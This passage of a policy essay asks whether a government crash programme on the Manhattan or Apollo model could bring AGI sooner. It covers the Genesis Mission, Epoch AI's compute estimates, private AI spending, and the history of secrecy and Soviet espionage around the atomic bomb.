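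Laye bases his rejection of a new Manhattan Project on a workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role. They were sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly, because private companies have the specialists and the technical lead. Laye writes that the exercise "confirmed" that such a project was not feasible, but the opinions of 11 people are limited evidence for that conclusion. He is also "certain" that his own plan would produce AIR-10 within a year, but gives no evidence.

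### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, seven months after Chessen and Martell's article, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, preferred the comparison with Apollo, as McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). Carl Coe, the Energy Department's chief of staff, later described the mission as "on par with" both, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

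The order requires the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is to connect the department's supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists could use it to train a model on government data, have AI agents suggest and test hypotheses, and automate some experiments. Kratsios's office coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

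The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges in February 2026 and had 33 by July. It also reports that officials presented the platform in a recorded video at a summit that month, which slightly disappointed some of the audience. Researchers can already use frontier models through the platform's Model Access Gateway.

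The first large round of awards began with a $293 million call for proposals in March 2026. It drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). On 22 July the department selected 278 projects, about one in eighteen. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to deliver, safer and cheaper to run. Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

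In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, which helped bring the year's total to 297 projects. One team will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion machine to improve how it runs, and another will develop chips that work in space and in high radiation. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" in the administration's new sense, which covers all AI. The projects do not aim to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

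### Where the money comes from

At the July summit the administration also announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. This total covers the grants, data and facilities that more than 15 agencies plan to contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and should not be confused with the value of the 278 awards. The Defense Department expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the following year. If both amounts count towards the total, the department accounts for close to a third of it.

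Much of this is not new money. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes the mission as a redirection of the Energy Department's resources, and understands that the $293 million was not new investment either. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Clare Zhang, 2026). The disagreement may partly be over whether an existing research budget that now pays for AI projects counts as diverted.

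Congress has been unenthusiastic. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for the mission's work across three offices (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). A stopgap measure funds the department at the previous year's levels until 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission's impact. He also wants Congress to write the mission into law so that it survives a change of president (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

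Unlike Kennedy, Trump launched his programme before asking Congress to pay for it. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition" but does not mention comparable spending, and the mission is far smaller. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in a single year, it would be about 4% of Epoch AI's $122 billion estimate for a peak year on the Manhattan Project's scale.

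### Manhattan or Apollo?

The mission's approach to secrecy is much closer to the Apollo model. The department publishes its challenges and awards, and plans to open parts of the platform to outside researchers and companies. In August 2026 it announced a family of open-weight scientific models, which anyone can download (Department of Energy, 2026). The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with the company Arcee. Around the time of the launch, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler argued in the journal *Science* that researchers who use AI should open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny.

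But some of the work is for nuclear weapons. One of the July challenges is to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components, and another is to develop materials for the nuclear arsenal. The executive order requires the platform to follow classification rules and the department to vet the platform's users. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, from a British research institute, points out that the order came with no public rules for when a model built on sensitive data would become classified. Such rules could decide how open the mission remains. If a chemistry model becomes secret because its training data included weapons research, university scientists may lose a tool they helped build.

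The Energy Department, a civilian agency, leads the Genesis Mission, and the Pentagon is contributing money and several challenges. The department is unusual for a civilian agency because it inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and still maintains the nuclear arsenal through its National Nuclear Security Administration.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Programme each had one overriding goal, whereas the Genesis Mission has 33 challenges, which include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the electricity grid and searching decades of NASA data. Doubling scientific productivity is a single goal, but unlike a Moon landing, it has no visible moment of completion. The order does not mention AGI. The mission therefore shows how the government might organise the use of AI in science, but provides very little evidence about whether it could build AGI.

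The Genesis Mission has spread participation widely. By November 2026 its projects involved 369 institutions. In July, 157 of the 342 institutions then taking part were companies and 142 were universities, but companies led only 19 of the 278 projects. Most companies were partners in work that a university or national laboratory led. The participants are still mainly research institutions and technology companies, and the order does not provide for anything like the local offices that Chessen and Martell want for small businesses.

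The mission covers other parts of their plan better, especially data. The order's central purpose is to make use of federal scientific datasets, which it describes as the largest such collection in the world, and the National Science Foundation is adding $100 million to prepare data for AI. Many of the challenges have civilian uses. On energy, researchers will use AI to design and run power plants, but the mission will not build them. The order requires cybersecurity and vetting but does not set up a programme of AI safety research. The mission's diplomacy is almost the opposite of what Chessen and Martell recommend. The mission includes a $1 billion partnership with Japan, but the order opens by declaring "a race for global technology dominance".

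The Genesis Mission is closer to the Apollo model than to the Manhattan model, even though the executive order mentions only the Manhattan Project. A commentary from the media company CAFE describes that choice as revealing, since the order could have cited Apollo or the Human Genome Project, both peaceful scientific programmes that Congress had voted for. It suggests that the wartime comparison makes an industrial policy harder to question.

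### Owner or tenant

The sharpest criticism concerns who owns the technology. Zhang Zhipeng (2025) argues in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that in the Manhattan Project the government hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, while in the Genesis Mission it buys services from technology companies and has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". Zhang notes that the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, so the government has no guaranteed money and must look to its industrial partners for resources.

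Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lux, the Genesis Mission's first new supercomputer, belongs to private partners. "ORNL is not buying the system, but we are leasing it", Gina Tourassi, one of the laboratory's directors, said in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Wright said at a conference in May 2026 that the government was "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them. Companies and other partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, more than five times what the Senate committee proposed for the mission in fiscal 2027. Partners report these contributions themselves, and providing access to a model can cost a company much less than it charges customers.

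Oak Ridge is also partly a landlord, though, since it operates Lux and supplies the building, electricity, cooling and data. The companies pay for the machines and both sides share the computing power, according to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). The larger Discovery computer, due to start work in 2029, came instead through an ordinary competitive procurement, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Zhang also makes too much of the order's reference to "proprietary" datasets, which the order lists alongside open and federal ones. The government's main contribution to the partnership is its own data, which no company could easily replace.

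In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li Yan (2025) sees nearly the opposite problem, that the mission gives the government too central a role. Li directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research organisation with links to the Chinese state. Discoveries in AI come from many places at once, Li argues, so a national platform that tries to steer all of them will miss much of what matters. Tourassi's account does not support this, since she describes the platform as a way of connecting separate computers and datasets and says that the laboratories do not "dictate how science is done".

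The order is less clear about who would own discoveries. It directed the Energy Secretary to write policies on the ownership, licensing and sale of inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments, without specifying what the policies should contain. CAFE objects that taxpayers were paying for research before anyone had settled the commercial terms. If a university team found a new drug using a company's model, a leased computer and federal health data, all three suppliers might want a share.

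The strongest evidence for Zhang's view is that the government does not own the frontier models on which its scientists are starting to rely. In 1946 Congress could vote to hand the bomb plants to a civilian commission because the government already owned them. In December 2025, by contrast, the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025), and researchers now choose a model through the gateway much as any other customer would. Genesis-Science-1 will be different, because anyone with a copy can go on using it once its weights are public. LawAI, a legal research institute, also sees the mission as a chance for the government to build its own capacity to understand and govern AI in science.

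## Whether a crash programme could bring AGI sooner

The Manhattan and Apollo models differ on secrecy and control, but both assume that a concentrated national effort reaches its goal sooner than companies would on their own. The bomb and the Moon landing support this assumption. Whether it holds for AGI depends on how clear a programme's goal would be, and on whether government money could speed up work that companies already fund on a huge scale.

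### A goal without a finish line

AGI offers no clear moment when everyone would know that the programme had succeeded. Everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the test in New Mexico, and anyone with a television could see that Apollo had. Martin, a historian of science, and Halina, a philosopher, raised this objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* in 2019, when calls for an AI crash programme were already common. They write that how to build a bomb was a "complicated, but clear" question. Physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space would explode, so they had to work out how to pack the atoms together.

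AI researchers have no comparable set of problems, and they don't agree on how to recognise AGI. Martin and Halina compare this with research on animal minds, where scientists still dispute which tests reveal sophisticated thinking. A government could choose narrower goals, such as beating the best human at a particular task, so that success would be obvious, but it would then have many separate projects instead of a single AGI programme.

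A programme may need only a test that its customer accepts, and the government could write one. Laye's plan for an "Operation Warp Speed" starts with such a test. But companies would then train their models to pass it, which would make a pass weaker evidence of AGI. Models also improve unevenly, so officials and contractors could argue for years over whether the work was finished. Congress stopped paying for Apollo once NASA had done what it promised, but an AGI programme might have no such end point and stop only when Congress lost patience.

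*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), published by Just Security and the Center for a New American Security, takes the objection further, arguing that AI is "not a discrete project with a clear endpoint" but a long effort across the whole of society. An article in Lawfare similarly criticises the administration's AI Action Plan for comparing the contest with China to the space race, because AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing.

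AI as a whole has no endpoint, but neither does spaceflight, and Kennedy picked one event within it, a Moon landing, that everybody could recognise. The main difficulty is that nobody has found an equivalent event for AI. The nearest candidate is a training run of a certain size by a certain date. That target is tempting because engineers can plan for it and auditors can check it, but a programme could hit it and still not have AGI.

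### The energy programmes after 1973

The federal energy programmes show what can happen when a government spends at Apollo's rate without a goal like Apollo's. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Congress moved most of the Atomic Energy Commission, including the Manhattan Project's old plants, into a new energy research agency, and in 1977 into the Department of Energy. Between 1975 and 1980, by Stine's figures, the government spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars on energy technology, compared with the long-run average of $3 billion. That matched Apollo's average, although it was a smaller share of a larger economy.

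The money had to serve conflicting goals. Making fuel from coal, for example, could reduce oil imports, but the fuel was dirty and expensive. Critics thought that the big demonstration plants were too elaborate and had too little to do with either existing research or the market. The best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was supposed to back large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986. The first cause Stine lists is that energy prices had fallen. Once oil was cheap again, private buyers had little reason to want a substitute. Stine's other causes include environmental problems, poor administration and a hostile White House.

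AGI would be unlikely to fail in that way, because AI already has buyers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), and Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could supply.

The conflict between goals is a closer parallel. Chessen and Martell want AGI both to benefit Americans broadly and to strengthen national security. If the programme produced a very capable model that both small businesses and foreign spies wanted, releasing it widely would serve the first goal but endanger the second, and officials could not tell from the programme's stated aim which to prefer. The Manhattan model has an advantage here because officials could settle some arguments by referring to its goal of "AGI before China", crude as it is.

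### When a sprint makes sense

Even a clear goal does not guarantee that money will help. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that AGI was "a 'Manhattan Project' away". They use the term "runway" for the period in which a massive engineering effort could succeed. A field reaches it when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide what remains into well-defined problems.

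Their central idea is "surface area", meaning how much of a problem people can usefully work on at the same time. If the United States had spent 4% or even 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, they argue, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet discovered fission, so nobody knew which engineering problems to spend the money on. By 1942 those problems were known, and Roosevelt could fund work on all of them at once.

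Governments can misjudge when AGI research is advanced enough for a crash programme to speed it up. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas consider an attempt to build AGI. They conclude that DARPA wrongly believed research had reached that stage.

In 2020 they saw three possibilities. The field might need more basic research before a crash programme could work, which they thought most likely. A crash programme might already be able to work, if making existing models much larger was enough. Or it might never be useful, because AGI would arrive through one unexpected and cheap discovery.

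Their judgement that AI had not reached the runway was reasonable at the time. No leading laboratory claimed to have a full roadmap, and no credible rumours of a secret government project had emerged. No laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could easily have afforded it. The financial evidence has since reversed. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

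### The signs in late 2026

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that the runway was near, and the two that concern money are now the easiest to see. One is that progress depends heavily on capital, which can grow faster than the supply of brilliant researchers. The other is the behaviour of insiders. Levin and Maas reasoned that a laboratory that suddenly sought and attracted far more funding had probably found productive ways to spend it.

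Building data centres does not necessarily mean that a company is betting AGI is close, because it may need them to meet demand for its products. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went on serving its products to users, and the other half on research and training.

Two more signs are the ability to pursue several approaches in parallel and to learn quickly which ones work. Both look strong. A laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago) could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once, and in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The companies' heavy use of AI to write code should also shorten the time between having an idea and seeing a result. But most of these experiments are variations on the transformer, so if that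 design has a limit, the companies may all reach it together.

The fifth sign is a reliable "production function", an estimate of how much performance a given amount of compute will produce. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the models have improved enormously. But performance has not risen smoothly with compute. Many people found OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointing when it appeared in February 2025. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. Companies found large gains elsewhere, notably by training models to reason through problems step by step. More compute still improves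 models, but there is no reliable estimate of how much AGI requires.

The last sign is a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. Nobody can write that list without first settling what AGI is, so the vague goal is an obstacle here too. Martin and Halina would add that scientists still lack a theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear physics of 1942. That matters less than it seemed to in 2019, because AI companies have built very capable systems without such a theory, much as engineers built steam engines long before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

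The signs suggest that AI is on a runway of some kind, since spending more money produces more capable models far more reliably than it did in 2020. Levin and Maas did not foresee that private companies would make the effort. They defined a sprint as an effort ten to a hundred times larger than existing projects, "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", and took $80 billion a year as the historical yardstick. Ten times OpenAI's compute budget would now be $500 billion a year, and a hundred times would be $5 trillion, or about 15% of American GDP. Companies have already begun the sprint if the measure is $80 billion a year, but if it is the multiple of existing projects, only the bottom of the range is even imaginable in peacetime.

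### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published the most careful attempt to calculate what a national project would gain. It measures the gain in compute, not in progress towards AGI.

1. **Budget.** The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $122 billion a year. The calculation uses twice that, $244 billion, based on the 0.8% of GDP that it attributes to NASA at its height.
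2. **Chips.** Three years at that rate makes $732 billion, of which 80% buys hardware. A dollar buys 30% more computing each year.
3. **Training run.** The project then uses all its chips to train one model for 100 days. They reach 40% of their theoretical speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles their output. The run comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.
4. **Pooling.** As a check, Epoch AI projects Nvidia's sales forward and supposes that the project takes over most of the AI hardware in the country. That would be equivalent to about 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.
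5. **Power.** Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, so Epoch AI concludes that electricity would not hold the project back.

The headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is around 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the companies' compute would by itself gain about one year. Most of the rest would come from devoting an unusually large share of the nation's chips to a single training run.

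Several of these steps are generous. Apollo's spending peaked at half the share of GDP assumed here. With $122 billion a year, the run in the third step would be half as large, a difference of five or six months at recent growth rates.

The power estimate is probably less than half of what the project would need. It appears to be based on the assumption that chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed draw 40% of their full power, but a busy chip draws most of its full power even at that speed. Without that assumption, the estimate would be about 18 gigawatts. A separate calculation from construction costs gives the same answer. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost of an AI campus at about $41 billion per gigawatt, so $732 billion would build roughly 18 gigawatts. That is twice the new gas capacity that Epoch AI relied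 on. Epoch AI also suggests requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer includes a power to requisition.

The estimated gain from pooling has held up better. Epoch AI assumed that a merger would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. By its newer figures, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the five leading American laboratories together had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as many. If compute grows four to five times a year, that increase equals nine to eleven months of growth. The project could gain more by also taking the chips that serve customers, but this would disrupt service for many people, since OpenAI's products alone have about a billion users.

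Some delays would remain however much the government spent. Engineers have to scale up gradually from smaller training runs to a very large one, and Epoch AI thinks this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took so long. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that this source of growth may run out after 2027. Data could also fall short. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a leading model in 2028 would need about 4.5 times more training data than is available.

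No national project began, so the forecast remains untested. The same post puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. A project that started now could not plausibly reach 150 times that amount in a little over a year, as it would have to do to meet Epoch AI's date. It might still plausibly reach a given amount of compute a year or so before the companies would on their own. The history of GPT-4.5 is a reason to expect that AGI itself would arrive sooner by a smaller margin.

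### Public money beside private money

Epoch AI noted that its figure of $244 billion a year was in line with what American companies were on course to spend on AI hardware anyway. Private spending has since far exceeded that.

A peak year on the historical scale, 0.4% of GDP, would now cost about $130 billion. Epoch AI's figure of $122 billion implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. The economy was growing at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If growth since mid-2025 has averaged 5% to 6%, GDP is now around $32.5 trillion.

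According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. At their third-quarter pace, the four companies spend $130 billion every eight weeks. Google alone spent $51 billion that quarter, more than the entire Manhattan Project, which cost roughly $36 billion in today's money according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026).

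| | Amount | Compared with $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest cloud and AI companies, capital spending in 2026 | $720–740 billion | 5.6 times |
| The same companies, third quarter only | $210 billion | 1.6 times |
| OpenAI, compute in 2026 | $50 billion | 0.4 times |
| Five leading laboratories, research and training compute in 2026 (rough estimate) | $90 billion | 0.7 times |

The first row exaggerates the contrast, because it includes Amazon's warehouses, data centres abroad and a great deal of computing for ordinary customers. The last row is a fairer comparison with a programme devoted to building AGI. It assumes that half of OpenAI's $50 billion goes on research and training, as in 2025, and that the other four laboratories stay in the same proportion to OpenAI as at the end of that year. On those assumptions, $130 billion of public money would more than double the compute available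 for frontier research. That increase equals six or seven months of growth at the recent pace of the largest training runs.

The government could buy that much computing capacity only if enough chips and electricity were available. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The Manhattan Project had no rival bidders for a uranium plant in 1942, whereas a new buyer with $130 billion today would mostly push up prices or take machines from other American companies.

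### What a government could still add

Supporters of a national programme can reply that the government has more to offer than money, and their best argument concerns electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first large computing cluster in just over four months, while Epoch AI notes that power plants above three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Van Nieuwerburgh considers reliable electricity, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. Governments control permits, can help decide where transmission lines go, and could use priority ratings to get transformers delivered sooner. If power is the slowest step, these measures would speed up the whole industry without the government having to run an AGI project or define AGI.

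Pooling resources would gain nine to eleven months, but only once. The combined project would still depend on the same supply of new chips, without the competition that drives companies to use them well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a project holding most of the necessary compute could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. The Manhattan Project could concentrate its experts partly because refugees from Europe had already gathered in American universities and partly because the country was at war. Martin and Halina doubt that a peacetime government could do the same with people who work for competing businesses.

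They think the electrical grid is a better comparison. It grew piecemeal from private beginnings, and governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. On this view, the state would still have plenty to do, mostly on standards and infrastructure.

Security is the state's clearest advantage, but it is a stronger reason for government involvement than for a crash programme. A RAND finding cited in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* and the forecasting workshop behind the Washington Examiner article both suggest that the companies are vulnerable to foreign spies. Protecting the model weights could preserve an American lead, but it would not bring AGI sooner, and vetting and restrictions would probably slow the work.

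Public money might matter more if private money ran short. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and Fitzgerald reports that it was negative for three of them in the third quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after its results. If investors pulled back, the government could pay for construction to continue. But it would need more resolve than it showed over energy research, for which federal funding fell through the 1980s along with the oil price.

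A government could do a lot with comparatively little money by funding research that companies neglect. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, as in Levin and Maas's third possibility, another giant cluster may not help find it. Five per cent of a programme costing $130 billion a year would be $6.5 billion, enough to support many small groups working on alternatives to the transformer, on learning from less data, or on ways to control existing systems.

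## Whether secrecy would work and what it would cost

A programme on the Manhattan model would fund research and keep it secret, to stop China from copying American work. The wartime project kept the bomb from Germany and Japan, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and most historians who have estimated the effect think the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Whether an AI programme would do better depends on what it tried to hide, because research methods leak much more easily than model weights.

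### Szilard's campaign

Scientists began the secrecy themselves, three years before the Army took over. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and when news of fission became public in January 1939, he asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. He won over colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published two papers in *Nature* that spring. The second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project, according to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

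Katja Grace assessed the campaign in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a study for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She concludes that the French publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. But she credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print, and thinks he probably slowed the German project. The delay may have mattered little, since Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

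The case of graphite shows how hard it is to judge the effect of secrecy. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite after a faulty measurement, and they never corrected the mistake. Secrecy may not be why, because Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

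Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, warned Stalin about a possible bomb after he noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign's main legacy was the institutions that grew out of it. The scientists' self-censorship became a system for screening journal articles, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy. Most of the people who built these arrangements expected them to end soon after the war.

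### How the Army kept the secret

The Army put its most sensitive work in remote places. At Hanford, in Washington State, it forced out about 1,200 residents to build the plutonium plants, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

General Groves wanted the tightest control at Los Alamos and at first planned to put the scientists in uniform. He gave way when many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected, but the site still became a military post. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the security measures there. A 9.5-foot fence with barbed wire, an alarm and 159 floodlights surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. Everyone needed a security clearance and a pass. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and security officers listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave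 the area only in emergencies.

The project also relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. Groves enforced this strictly between sites. He forbade discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and engineering details from Oak Ridge and Chicago, even though the laboratory needed them. Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion and held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained, and the two agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not.

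Major John Lansdale's counterintelligence staff vetted workers and watched the sites, according to CSIS. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the Manhattan Project's official history counts more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the terrible energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. People who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning. According to the official history, people kept secrets mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the troops, and much less because of the threat of punishment.

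### How the Soviet Union got in

Soviet intelligence found informants with other loyalties. In September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project, it learned that Britain and the United States were interested in an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister.

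Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and offered his services to the Soviets later that year. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked in the Theoretical Division and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian says that Fuchs also told the Soviets about a property of plutonium that ruled out the simplest bomb design. They could not have discovered this themselves at the time, because they had no plutonium to test.

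Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in late 1944, when he was 19. He supplied less than Fuchs, but his material on the bomb's design supported what Fuchs had sent. This support was valuable because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, had suspected the earliest reports from Britain were a trap. Hall and Fuchs both volunteered, and neither knew the other was spying. A third spy at the laboratory, the machinist David Greenglass, did not know about them either.

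Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security staff listened to phone calls and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages. Elsewhere, secrecy sometimes protected suspects. The historian Harvey Klehr told Pruitt of History.com that officials did not want the chemist Clarence Hiskey arrested because charging him would have exposed the project.

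The Department of Energy's historians doubt that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project, given the size of their network and the number of Americans sympathetic to communism.

### How much time the spies saved

The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, says the usual estimate is one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Ord traces the two-year figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on intelligence about plutonium. Spies told Moscow in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which the Soviets might otherwise have learned only in August 1945.

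Wellerstein thinks any such figure is hard to defend, because Soviet scientists repeated the work independently. They did so partly because Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Kurchatov still valued the information highly, writing that it let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

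The spies could not provide uranium or factories. Holloway says more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project by 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. The Soviets had a very detailed bomb design by October 1945 but did not test one until August 1949, four years after the Americans.

### Ord's argument about safety

Given this history, Ord thinks espionage would defeat a plan to build more powerful AI systems first and work out how to control them just before they reach AGI. Even a group with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Those rivals would then be "only just behind", leaving the group almost no time to work on safety, so safety and control research has to proceed alongside capabilities work.

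The range of two months to two years depends on how one dates each breakthrough. The British finding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in about two months. But American scientists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, and by Ord's own dates the Soviets learned this almost three years later.

A larger problem is that leaked ideas may not be enough to produce a close rival. The Soviets had the ideas behind the atomic bomb early and were still four years behind the United States. A country that stole American AI methods but had far fewer advanced chips might also stay well behind.

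Ord's conclusion holds despite both objections, because a project cannot rely on a lead it cannot measure. In 1946 American officials did not know what Fuchs had given away. If an AI project postponed its safety work because it believed it was two years ahead, it might discover too late that a rival had the same system. Plans to use a lead for caution, such as Aschenbrenner's three-month delay when safety tests are ambiguous, also rely on a lead that the project cannot measure.

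### What an AI project could keep secret

How far Ord's comparison applies to AI depends on whether the information to be protected is a published method, an unpublished method or the weights of a trained model.

Nobody can make published methods secret again. CSIS, which favours a large role for the Army, accepts that AI rests on known mathematics and model designs, and that most innovation now refines them. A programme started today would be in Szilard's position after January 1939, when he could hold back the next results but not the discovery of fission.

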